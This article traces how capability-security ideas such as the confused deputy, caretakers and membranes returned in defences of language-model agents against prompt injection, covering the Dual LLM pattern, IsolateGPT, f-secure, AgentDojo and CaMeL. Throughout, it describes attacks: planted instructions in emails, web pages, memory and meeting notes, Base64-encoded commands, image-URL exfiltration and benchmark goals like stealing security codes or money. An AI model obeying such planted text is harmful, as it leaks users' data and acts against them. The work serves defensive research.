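# The return of capability-security ideas in language-model agent security since 2023

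## Capability security before 2023 and the problem that agents posed

Capability security controls what a program can do to files, networks, devices and other programs. A program starts with no power over anything outside itself and acts only through capabilities, which are unforgeable grants that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. On mainstream operating systems, by contrast, a program can do nearly everything that the user's account allows. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with the card game Solitaire. The game needs a window to draw in, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. On an ordinary computer it could also search the player's email and sell what it found, without breaking any rule of the system. Under the principle of least authority, each program should hold only the power its present job needs, so Solitaire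 would get only the window, the clicks and the one file.

Researchers built operating systems and programming languages on this idea from the 1960s onward, but none replaced the mainstream ones. Interest revived after 2023, when developers began connecting language models to mailboxes, code repositories and company databases, and found that a model that reads hostile text can misuse any power it has. Writers on AI often use "capability" to mean something a model can do, but here it is used only in the security sense.

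### How an agent works, and how text takes it over

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop, and the description fits other agents too. A language model reads a running transcript, called the context, and proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a body. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer transcript and proposes the next step. The model can affect the outside world only through the harness, which commonly runs with the user's own privileges.

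The weak point is the context, which holds the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and whatever the tools have returned, which may include web pages, emails and error messages from strangers. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. A developer can mark the untrusted portions and train the model to give them less weight. But the model still chooses its next step based on the whole sequence, and nothing in its design ensures that it will report an instruction in an email rather than follow it. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model treats as instructions.

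At first people studied the attack in chatbots, where the person typing was also the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone outside the conversation, which they called indirect prompt injection. They built a test application on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with tools to search the web, open addresses, read and send email, look into an address book and keep notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so the application could not reach real systems. When the application read an email with planted instructions, it looked up the address book and sent the same instructions to the contacts in it, whose own assistants might then read them. In another trial the model stored part of the attack in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user told it to look up the last conversation, which restarted the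 attack. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product, also followed instructions that the team hid in the comments of a local web page, where a human reader would not see them.

These were demonstrations, and the team did not measure success rates, though they report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. They traced the problem to data and instructions being "not disentangled" in such systems. They could not imagine a foolproof fix, and they were pessimistic about filters for a reason that still applies. A filter general enough to recognise a disguised instruction may itself be manipulated by it, while a simpler filter may miss an encoded one. Bing Chat had already decoded and followed an instruction that the team wrote in Base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters.

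Model developers have since trained their systems to distrust instructions from untrusted sources, which reduces attacks but has not eliminated them. Bouras and colleagues cite measured attack success rates of up to 84% against commercial coding editors. They also cite a flaw that researchers recorded in the editor Cursor in 2025, which could allow planted text to cause an attacker's code to run on the developer's machine. Training and filtering both still rely on a probabilistic judgement about whether a piece of text is an instruction, so an attacker who can retry needs that judgement to fail only once.

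### The confused deputy

Such attacks exploit a fault that is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features customers used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Customers were not supposed to write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler itself permission to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

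Then a customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file by that name for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records. The customer could not have written to BILL directly, and the staff had granted the licence for STAT without considering BILL.

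Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and the list would need updating whenever someone added another. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state whether it was using its own licence or its customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some powers had nothing to do with files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

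Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their powers apart. A confused deputy, in his sense, is a program with legitimate power that is led to use it for someone who lacks that power. In the capability-based fix, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the debugging output's destination instead of a file name. The compiler also holds a capability for the statistics file, which it received from the staff. It uses the staff's capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, and the operating system has no licence to look up. A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability for BILL to hand over, so the attack cannot begin.

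Miller and Shapiro illustrate both styles with two everyday commands in Unix, the family of operating systems to which Hardy compared Tymshare's. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two strings. The program needs access to every file its user can open, because the strings could name any of them. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the program two open handles. Those handles provide all the access the job requires, although in practice Unix also gives `cat` the user's full permissions.

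That surplus is ambient authority. A program has it because of the account it runs under, and needs only to name a resource to act on it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy. Because the program cannot specify which of its powers it is using, it cannot reserve a power for a particular purpose.

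Miller has come to think that Hardy's term "confused deputy" is a bad name. At a 2025 meeting of Blockchain Commons, a non-profit that develops digital infrastructure, he said that it wrongly suggests the deputy has a bug and a better deputy would avoid the problem. He had proposed "commingled authority" to Hardy, by analogy with bank accounts that mix money meant for different purposes. Hardy accepted the phrase, but it never caught on. Miller's complaint has some bearing on agents, since much of the effort against prompt injection goes into making the agent a better deputy.

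### From the compiler to the email agent

Nearly every part of Hardy's story has a counterpart when a user lets an agent handle a mailbox and a stranger sends a message asking the agent to forward the user's latest bank statement.

| Tymshare's compiler | An email agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model together with its harness |
| A licence to write in SYSX, which staff granted for the sake of STAT | A login to the mail account, which the user granted for ordinary correspondence |
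| A customer with no right to write to BILL | A stranger with no right to read the mailbox |
| The name BILL, given as a destination for output | A request in the body of a message |
| The operating system checks the licence and opens the file | The mail server checks the login and sends the message |
| Debugging text replaces the billing records | The bank statement goes to the stranger |

Each check in the right-hand column succeeds, as it did at Tymshare, because the agent does hold the power being checked. The same fix also works for agents. If the user asks for a summary of this morning's mail, the harness can give the agent a capability to read those messages and none to send anything. The stranger's text may still lead the model to propose forwarding a message, but the harness will have no capability to send it.

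An agent is more exposed than the compiler in two respects. Tymshare's customer controlled only a file name, and the compiler would only write debugging output to that file. An attacker who controls text in a model's context can also choose the operation, and can choose it from all the connected tools. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the software-security company Semgrep, describes an application connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a command line through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which AI applications find and call outside tools. The application holds the combined powers of all four, so a poisoned email can trigger a shell command.

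The other difference weakens the capability solution itself. Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that doesn't get confused, but doesn't guarantee it. The deputy must still keep track of which capability it received for which purpose. This is easy for a compiler, because a programmer decides once which capability each output statement uses. A language model makes that choice again at every step, based on a transcript that a stranger may have helped to write. If it has one capability to read the mailbox and another to reply to the stranger, planted text may lead it to use both as granted and send private mail in the reply.

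Capabilities therefore limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine what it does within that limit. Either the harness has to withhold dangerous combinations of powers from a model that reads untrusted text, or the model that plans must never read such text, as in the two-model designs proposed in 2023.

### Capabilities and access lists

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Henry Levy's 1984 history of the subject, though some earlier machines had similar addressing. They were designing the supervisor program of a computer that would run many users' programs at once. Their design gave each computation a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object and specified what the computation could do with it.

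A capability must be unforgeable, even though everything in a computer is a string of bits. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described one way to achieve this. Every word of memory carries an extra bit, which is off for ordinary data and on for a capability, a word that the processor accepts as permission to access some region of memory. Ordinary instructions that write to memory always turn the bit off, so a program can't use them to create a capability, whatever pattern of bits it computes. A language model's context has no equivalent bit, so an instruction from the user and a sentence from a web page are the same kind of data there.

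The main alternative to capabilities is the access-control list, which is attached to a resource and specifies who may use it. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by long-standing capability designers, explains it with the example of the Save button in Microsoft Word. When Word requests permission to write a file, the operating system checks whether the user may write that file. The decision depends on identity, and any program the user runs is identified as the user.

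Access lists and capabilities differ in how a request names its target and how rights change over time. Textbooks often present them as the same information in different order. In a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth, because the table shows only who has access at one moment. With access lists, the requester supplies a name and the system looks up the requester's right, so a stranger who controls the name can misuse that right. A capability combines the name and the right. Access lists also need stable names for whoever appears on them, so administrators write them for people and accounts, and rarely for a single run of a program. A helper that an agent starts for thirty seconds has no natural place on such a list.

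Saltzer and Schroeder also described three problems with capabilities. Suppose Doe gives Smith a capability to read a file and then remembers that the file contains something confidential. Doe cannot revoke the capability, because Smith may have put copies anywhere. Smith may also have passed copies to others without Doe's knowledge. And if Doe wants to know who can read the file now, someone has to search the whole system. An access list handles all three problems fairly well, because Doe can delete Smith's name or read the list to see who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a compromise in which capabilities do the fast checking at the lowest layer of the machine and access lists above them record who may do what.

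Later capability designers replied that their critics had assumed a capability is a string that anyone can copy and hand to anyone. In the systems that most of these designers built, a capability is a reference to an object, and holding the reference is the only way to act on that object. They call a capability in this strict sense an "object capability". A program can pass a reference only to something it already holds a reference to. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, she must already hold references to both. If no chain of references leads from a group of programs to Bob, nothing in the group can pass him anything. Miller and Shapiro put this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". This answers the worry about uncontrolled spread for object-capability systems, but not for systems that rely on secret strings that work for whoever presents them. Many of the credentials that companies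 issue to agents are strings of that sort.

### Withdrawing and narrowing a grant

Revocation means withdrawing a capability after granting it. David Redell had already published a solution when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, and they discuss it. He proposed that a capability should lead to its target through an intermediate object that the owner can destroy. Miller and Shapiro's version is a caretaker, a small forwarding object that can limit or cut off access to one resource. Alice gives Bob the forwarder and keeps control of it. The function names in the sketches here are invented.

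```
[access, off_switch] = make_caretaker(calendar);  agent.start(access)
off_switch.revoke()     # the agent still holds "access", which now does nothing
```

Strictly speaking, Alice has not revoked any capability. Bob, or the agent, still has permission to call the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes calls on. Miller and Shapiro use this case to distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through others. Security writers often confuse the two. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob its contents whenever he asks, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. Similarly, an agent with no payment tool has some authority over money if it can email an accountant who pays the invoices that arrive.

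The distinction preserves revocation but complicates auditing. A list of the programs with permission to use the calendar will include the caretaker but not the agent. Miller and Shapiro take this as proof that looking at permissions alone is useless. Saltzer and Schroeder's third complaint also survives in part, because an auditor now has to understand what each forwarding object does before saying who can reach what.

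A forwarder need not pass everything on. Attenuation means deriving a narrower capability from a broader one before handing it over.

```
invoices = read_only(mailbox.folder("Invoices"))
agent.start(invoices)     # no other folder, and no sending
```

Besides limiting damage, narrow grants help avoid Hardy's fault. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, observes that a grant covering many resources brings the fault back, because the holder must name the intended resource separately from the grant that gives the right to use it. It proposes that the holder first derive a grant for that single resource, then use the derived grant.

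Miller and Shapiro concede in a footnote that the simple caretaker works only if the object behind it never hands out a direct reference to itself. A mailbox, for example, might return a message that links back to the mailbox. Anyone who fetched that message through the caretaker could then bypass the caretaker. A membrane prevents this by wrapping everything that comes through, and everything that comes through those things in turn, so that one switch controls access to all of it.

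```
[inbox, off_switch] = make_membrane(mailbox);  message = inbox.first()
off_switch.revoke()     # "inbox" and "message" both stop working
```

All three devices leave open where the first, broad capability comes from and who decides how to narrow it. A powerbox is a trusted component that holds a user's powers and gives a program only those the user selects. The familiar model is the file-open dialog. In most systems, the dialog gives the program a file name, and the program uses its own ambient authority to open the file. A powerbox instead opens the file itself and gives the program access to that file alone.

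```
attachment = powerbox.user_picks_file("Choose a file to attach")
agent.attach(attachment)     # the agent has no way to open any other file
```

The user names the file and grants access to it in a single action, with no separate permission prompt. This works well when a person is present and the program needs one thing at a time. It works less well for an agent that may need forty files over an afternoon, some of which no one can predict.

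### Capabilities and labels

Neither a capability nor an access list controls what happens to information once a program has legitimately read it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control over later use as a further kind of protection, which they called putting strings on information. Their first example was a tax adviser who must see a client's income but should not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Their computing example was ADEPT, a time-sharing system that tracked the secrecy level of every input to a file and automatically marked the output with the highest of those levels. They described such systems as rare and their mechanisms as incomplete.

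ADEPT's mark is a label, which is metadata attached to a piece of data that records where the data came from or who may see it. A capability lets the program that holds it perform an action, whereas a label has an effect only when another component reads it and blocks an action, such as sending a "private" text to an outside address. In the email example, a capability to reply to the stranger determines where a message can go but not what it may contain. A label on the bank statement would let a component block the statement's contents from being sent, provided the label stays attached when the model processes the statement.

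Capabilities can control the flow of information when the parties are separate programs. Miller and Shapiro demonstrate this with two programs that share one stored number. One program can only write the number and the other can only read it, so information passes in one direction. This construction depends on keeping the two programs apart, which is impossible when a single model has read both a bank statement and a stranger's message. Everything the model writes afterwards may draw on either text, so a cautious system has to give all of it the most restrictive label of anything in the context, as ADEPT did with its files. Designers of agents after 2023 nonetheless used the word "capability" for both permissions to read or write and these restrictive labels, and some of their later disputes began with this double meaning.

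## 2023 and 2024: keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's latest email. By April 2023 he had concluded that nobody knew how to reliably stop a language model from obeying instructions in such an email. In a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), he proposed dividing the assistant's work between two models so that developers could build something safe in the meantime. The best defence at the time was to ask the user to approve every action, but Willison expected that to fail because people who see many such requests learn to click "OK" without reading them.

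In his design, the privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can trigger tool calls, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller, his name for the harness, sits between the two models, runs them and talks to the user. When a tool or the quarantined model returns untrusted text, the controller stores the text under a variable name and gives the privileged model only that name. The post uses names such as `$VAR1`, while Willison's later description of the pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses the more descriptive `$email-summary-1`.

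His worked example is a request to summarise the latest email.

| Step | From | To | What passes | Does it include text from the email? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Controller | The request for a summary | No |
| 2 | Controller | Privileged model | The same request | No |
| 3 | Privileged model | Controller | An instruction to fetch one email and store it as `$VAR1` | No |
| 4 | Mail tool | Controller | The email, which the controller stores | Yes |
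| 5 | Privileged model | Controller | An instruction to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1` | No |
| 6 | Controller | Quarantined model | The summarising prompt, with the email in place of the name | Yes |
| 7 | Quarantined model | Controller | The summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` | Possibly |
| 8 | Controller | Privileged model | A notice that the summary is ready | No |
| 9 | Privileged model | Controller | An instruction to display a short heading followed by `$VAR2` | No |
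| 10 | Controller | User | The heading and the summary | Possibly |

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The quarantined model reads the instruction at step 6 and may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model may have such a tool, but it has received only the user's request, two variable names and a notice, so the worst result is a false or misleading summary.

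Even a summary can leak data if the controller displays it without safeguards. Planted text could make the quarantined model write an image address containing private data, and the user's device would send that data to the attacker's server just by loading the image. Willison therefore wants the controller to restrict images tightly and display links only if they match an approved list.

He allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, such as "urgent" and "routine", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. A stranger could still get an email into the wrong category, but could not write a new instruction. The pattern protects the plan but not the data, so planted text can still change a value that the quarantined model extracts, such as the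 address for a reply.

### Handles and sealed boxes

Programmers had long used opaque handles, which are names for things a program can't inspect. For example, when a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a small number and keeps the record of the open file in a table that the program can't alter. The program then uses the number to read or write the file.

*Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973) describes a stricter mechanism. A function creates a matching pair of operations, "seal" and "unseal". Sealing an object produces a new object that any program may store or pass on, but every operation on it fails except the matching unseal. In a manual, the Spritely Institute, which develops object-capability software, compares this to a lunch delivery. The driver carries a sealed can and can check which kitchen it came from, but only the customer can open it. Processors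 can enforce the same rule, as Open Secura's *Sealing opaque types* shows on CHERI, a processor design in which pointers to memory are capabilities. A program can pass a sealed pointer around, but any attempt to follow or change it fails.

The privileged model resembles the driver, since it can direct `$VAR1` to a destination without reading its contents. But a seal protects the contents from the driver, while Willison's variable keeps untrusted text from influencing the model.

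Unlike a Unix file handle, `$VAR1` also grants no rights. A Unix program can write to a file because it holds a handle opened for writing. The privileged model can send email because the controller connected it to an email tool at the start, and it could do so even if no variable existed. It can also pass `$VAR1` to any tool it has, whether or not the user would want that tool to receive the email `$VAR1` stands for.

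Willison described the most dangerous prompt injections as confused deputy attacks. Hardy's remedy for such attacks was to have the deputy act through specific capabilities. Willison instead leaves the privileged model's powers unchanged and keeps untrusted text away from it, so in capability terms the model still has more authority than its current task needs.

### A separate model for each application

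Willison published an untested design. In 2024 two research teams built and tested systems that separated the parts of an assistant, though each team divided the assistant differently.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) deals with assistants that run applications from outside developers. The team first released the system in March 2024 as SecGPT. In products such as ChatGPT, the descriptions of several applications shared one context, so any of them could influence how the model used the others. In one demonstration, a ride-hailing application contained an instruction to add $10 to a rival's fares, and an unprotected assistant followed it.

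IsolateGPT runs each application in its own operating-system process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an application and passes it the data it needs. If an email application needs a file from a cloud drive, its spoke must ask the hub for a function that provides the file. Ordinary programs, not models, carry the messages and check that each one has the declared format. The user approves the exchange and sees a warning if the hub's plan for the request did not include it.

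Each application thus starts with no access to the others, as a capability designer would want, but the grants are broader than capabilities usually are. A user can approve one exchange, a session or all future exchanges between two applications, and a permanent approval does not specify which file or message the applications may share. IsolateGPT still requires fresh consent for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

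The team tested the system with GPT-4 on 1,598 attacks. Of these, 1,054 came from InjecAgent, an existing collection of prompt injections in tool results, and the team added 544 that tried to steal data from the assistant's memory. About 20% succeeded against an otherwise similar assistant without isolation. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning. The team counts these attacks as stopped because it assumes that users refuse when they see a warning, a habit Willison expected people to lose. The result also gives little indication of how often harmless requests would trigger warnings, and frequent false alarms would make users lose that habit sooner.

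IsolateGPT matched the unprotected assistant on the team's tests of ordinary work. It increased running time by less than 30% for about three-quarters of the requests, but requests that needed several applications took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. Model fees were 1.85 times as high in a sample of requests.

Attacks within a single application were outside the project's scope. The model in an email spoke reads the mail and also plans what to do with it, so a hostile message can still take over that spoke. Isolation stops the message from reaching the cloud drive without permission, but it does not separate the planner from untrusted text.

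### Labels that decide what the planner may read

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, September 2024) puts the boundary inside the task. Its system, "f-secure" (short for "flow-secure"), uses a model as the planner and ordinary software to carry out the steps, as Willison's design does. It adds a security monitor, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and checks the label before the planner can read the data.

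If the user asks for a summary of an outside file, the planner first writes a step that reads the file. The monitor stores the contents and gives the planner a reference, `{Data_output:1}`. When the planner tries to load the contents, the monitor blocks the attempt because they are labelled "untrusted". The planner can still write a second step that sends `{Data_output:1}` to a separate model for summarising. The monitor labels the summary "untrusted" too, because every result gets the label of its least trusted input.

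The labels let the planner read some retrieved emails, which Willison's stricter rule forbids. In one test, the user asked the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. The search found two emails from co-workers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and a third from an attacker who wanted the budgets. The monitor withheld the attacker's email but let the planner read the co-workers' emails, so the planner could see that a notification was due. The same attack succeeded against SecGPT. Because the user's request already involved reading and sending mail, SecGPT classified the attacker's message as part of the job, and the user authorised it.

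The team also proved a property of the design. Let q be the user's request and π a sequence of steps that the planner might produce. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information that the system can reach, with the same trusted data but any differences whatever in the untrusted data. Then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

An attacker who rewrites the untrusted data therefore can't make any plan more or less likely. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it would still hold if the model were replaced.

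The protection depends on how data is labeled. If a co-worker forwards a stranger's message and the monitor labels everything from that co-worker as trusted, the stranger's words reach the planner. Untrusted data could also, in principle, change the plan by making a tool fail, because the monitor then gets another step from the planner. The team excluded attacks that only make a component unavailable.

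On InjecAgent, f-secure reduced attack success to zero with all four models the team tried. Without it, the success rate for the basic attacks ranged from 17.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 51.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In tests of ordinary tasks, f-secure with GPT-4 Turbo completed every task in two sets and 95% in a third. But the team labelled all tool results as untrusted in the attack tests and as trusted in the ordinary tasks. The monitor therefore had nothing to withhold during the ordinary tasks, and the completion rates don't measure how much useful work the system can do when its main restriction applies.

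### AgentDojo, a shared test

A fair test of an agent defence has to measure security and usefulness in the same runs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, which later work on agent defences has also used. It simulates four settings in which an agent reads and changes stored data through tools. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and separate attacker goals, and every task is paired with every goal.

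| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |
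| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

The benchmark plants the attacker's text only in material the agent needs to read for its task, and only where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page. The standard attack is a note written as if by the user, which addresses the model by name and asks it to do the attacker's task first. After the run, ordinary code checks the stored data to see whether the agent transferred money or sent an email. The team didn't use a language model as the judge because planted text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

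AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. The other two are measured over pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Utility and attack success have to be read together, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. An attack can also fail to reach its goal but still stop the agent from finishing the user's task.

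The 2024 scores are out of date, but they illustrate the point. GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks without an attack and about 50% under attack, and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of the pairs. Command R+, a weaker model from Cohere, carried out the attacker's goal in only 1%, but completed just 25% of the user tasks without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task for the same reason they fail at the user's.

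One of the defences they tried was a simple form of least authority. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it would need for the user's task, and the harness withheld the rest. This reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 7.5%. It could not help in the 17% of pairs where the user's task needed the same tools as the attacker's, or in tasks where the agent must read something before it knows which tools it needs. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that if an agent keeps its context from one task to the next, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait until the right tools become available.

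AgentDojo's developers intended it to grow, with new attacks for each new defence, because a defence can easily stop a fixed attack and fail against a slightly different one. Researchers still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on the four original settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairs.

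### What Willison thought of his own design

Willison called his solution "pretty bad" in the post that introduced it. His main worry was that it would be hard to build. Developers keep adding features, and each one is another place where untrusted text might reach the privileged model. A single such mistake would waste all the effort spent on separation. Developers also like to feed one model's output into another, and he warned that an injection can survive several of these steps.

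The pattern also does not protect users from being persuaded to leak private data. The quarantined model's summary could tell the user to copy scrambled text containing that data into a website in return for a funny picture. The pattern also treats all user input as trusted, so a user who pastes a stranger's email into a request exposes the privileged model to untrusted text.

Willison also expected the assistant to be less pleasant to use. His opening example, a to-do list updated from a colleague's email, shows why. The quarantined model can extract the action items and the controller can add them to the list, but the privileged model can't read them, so it can't tell that one of them is a meeting that belongs in the calendar.

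## March 2025: CaMeL and the dispute over what it called capabilities

Willison's pattern protected an agent's plan but not the data the plan acted on. In March 2025 Debenedetti, first author of AgentDojo, and colleagues published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a Google DeepMind system meant to protect both. CaMeL keeps the privileged and quarantined models and adds an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every tool call. Willison called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that did not just add more AI. Mark Miller, co-author of *Paradigm Regained*, thought the technique could be valuable but disputed both the word "capabilities" and the claim to strong guarantees.

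### A planted address

The CaMeL paper's main example is the request "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. Suppose an attacker edits the notes to say that Bob has a new address. Under Willison's pattern, the privileged model writes the same plan whether or not the notes have been edited.

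| Step in the plan | Result with honest notes | Result with the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The notes | The notes and the attacker's line |
| Have the quarantined model extract the document's name | The budget | The budget |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | Bob's address | The attacker's address |
| Fetch the document | The budget | The budget |
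| Send the document to the extracted address | Bob receives the budget | The attacker receives the budget |

The privileged model never reads the attacker's line, and the same tools run in the same order. Only the value of one variable has changed. Requiring the quarantined model to return a valid email address doesn't help, because the attacker's address is valid. The attacker's line could also substitute another document's name, so that Bob receives a confidential file he never asked for. Willison wrote that this flaw in his design was new to him.

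### How CaMeL tracks data

In CaMeL the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which the team chose because language models already write Python well. For the request about Bob it would look roughly like this, with invented function names:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
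address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time, so it can record that `name` and `address` both derive from `notes`, and that `document` depends on `name`. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of the system, describes two kinds of metadata that each value carries. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. Both are labels, like ADEPT's secrecy marks, although the CaMeL paper calls them capabilities.

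Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. If the policy denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

One possible policy lets `send_email` run only if the recipient is trusted. The address in the example comes from the notes, which an outsider may have edited, so it isn't trusted unless the user's policies list it. The attacker's address fails this test, but so does Bob's real address if he is a new contact, because it comes from the same file and carries the same label. The user then has to look at the address and decide whether to allow the email.

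Another policy compares the recipient with the document's permitted readers. The attacker is not among them, so the call fails. A call that sends the document to Bob succeeds if he already has access to it. This policy would also block a planted document name if it led to a file that Bob may not read, but not if it led to a different file that he may read.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the user's request but none of the notes, addresses or documents.

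### Miller's objection

CaMeL reached capability designers through the security writer Bruce Schneier. In April 2025, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier wrote that CaMeL seemed "an important advance" and quoted an article that credited it with capability-based access control. On 17 May, Alan Karp forwarded Schneier's piece to cap-talk, a mailing list for capability designers, in *Capabilities and prompt injection* (Karp 2025). Karp recalled that Hewlett-Packard had hired Schneier's company in 1999 to review E-speak, a product that used lists of capabilities, and that the review had called E-speak's security flawed because it relied on hiding names. Karp guessed that Schneier "finally groks capabilities".

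Twenty minutes later Miller replied with a note he had written in April. The note responded to Willison's description of CaMeL's capabilities as "effectively tags" that policies can use to allow or deny actions. In what he called a brief and cursory reaction, Miller wrote that these tags "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps". He explained that he had coined "ocap" because people already used the word "capability" so loosely that it meant nothing. He considered the worst example to be "POSIX capabilities", flags that divide up a Unix administrator's powers. He said he was not criticising the paper, and that taint tracking, which the description resembled, could be very valuable for this problem.

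Miller also thought that taint tracking was probably a good security technique if the model writing the code was merely fallible and sometimes wrote something exploitable by mistake. But a fallible programmer might, with some tiny probability, write anything that a malicious one would, so a hard guarantee has to hold against malicious code. Miller thought this would take something like full information-flow control, which also covers what a program reveals through which branches it takes. He expected a checker that enforced this to reject too much correct code, unless the human or model writing the code had been trained to satisfy it.

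### Labels and object capabilities

Miller was right to object to CaMeL's use of the word "capabilities". A CaMeL label has almost nothing in common with an object capability except that both can lead to a refused tool call.

| | Object capability | CaMeL label |
|---|---|---|
| What it belongs to | A resource, such as a channel to Bob | A value, such as the text of an address |
| What a program can do by holding it | Use the resource | Nothing |
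| What stops an unwanted action | The program has no reference to act through | A policy reads the label and denies the call |
| What happens when a program derives something from it | The result can be narrower in power | The result inherits the restrictions |
| What happens if it goes missing | The program can't act | The value may pass as trusted |

The difference in the last row affects security as well as terminology. If a programmer forgets to pass on a capability, the program doesn't work and the programmer will probably notice, but a lost label can go unnoticed because the program still runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an example in CaMeL's interpreter, where inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text produced a result that the interpreter treated as trusted.

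CaMeL also leaves in place the ambient authority that capability designers set out to remove. The plan gives `send_email` a string, and the tool can send to any address that the string contains. The policy must then determine whether that use was intended. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead uses a file-reading function that accepts only a `Path`, an unforgeable value that a program can derive only from another `Path` covering the same directory or a larger one. The system rejects agent-written code that passes the string `"/etc/passwd"` before the code runs. The paper handles information flow separately, with labels that it does not call capabilities.

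Others continued to use the word loosely. Bouras and colleagues wrote in 2026 that CaMeL "also uses capabilities", but they declined to call their own system an object-capability system because its model still names resources with strings. Garby and colleagues give a reason to think the two ideas are closer than Miller suggested. They treat a capability as a token labelled "trusted" that certain operations require, so a label system could in principle express capability rules.

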